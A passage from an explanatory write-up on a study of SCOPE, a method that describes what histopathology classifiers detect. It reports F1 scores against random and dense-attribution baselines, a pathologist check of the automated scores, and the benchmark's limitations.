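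Lazard and colleagues tested this on seven tasks in six organs, choosing cancers whose appearance is already well understood. A language model gave each description an F1 score, where 1 is perfect, by comparing it with a reference that pathologists had helped to prepare.

| How the terms were chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.09 |
| Dense attribution, all terms | 0.11 |
| Dense attribution, 25 highest scores per tile | 0.31 |
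| Sparse attribution, tile by tile | 0.47 |
| Sparse attribution, whole slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Dense attribution did no better than random terms (p = 0.58). Without that baseline, a reader might have mistaken its 0.11 for a weak but real result. For one type of brain tumour, SCOPE recovered the textbook signs, including round, uniform cells with clear halos around the nucleus.

The automated scores are more credible than usual because a pathologist separately graded 47 of the descriptions, and the two sets of F1 scores had a correlation of 0.87. The most common error the pathologist found was a mention of something that doesn't belong in the organ, sometimes because the model gave nearly the same vector to two different terms. Replacing the image-and-text model with either of two alternatives lowered the descriptions' F1 score to 0.27 or 0.22, even though the classifiers remained accurate.

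The benchmark scores descriptions by how well they match the textbook, which may differ from how the classifier works. If a classifier relied on a staining artefact, a correct description of it would score badly. An incorrect description could also score well, because the amounts assigned to the terms can carry extra information, as with leakage in concept bottlenecks. Lazard and colleagues reduce these risks by choosing cancers that differ in known ways, but can't rule them out.

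They also applied SCOPE to 26 tasks, such as predicting a tumour's molecular type, for which the relevant tissue features are mostly unknown, and published 34 descriptions as hypotheses. They suggest testing these by having experts grade the proposed features in new patients and checking whether the grades predict the tumour type. Finding out whether the descriptions help pathologists make better decisions would take an experiment like those with the radiologists and dermatologists.
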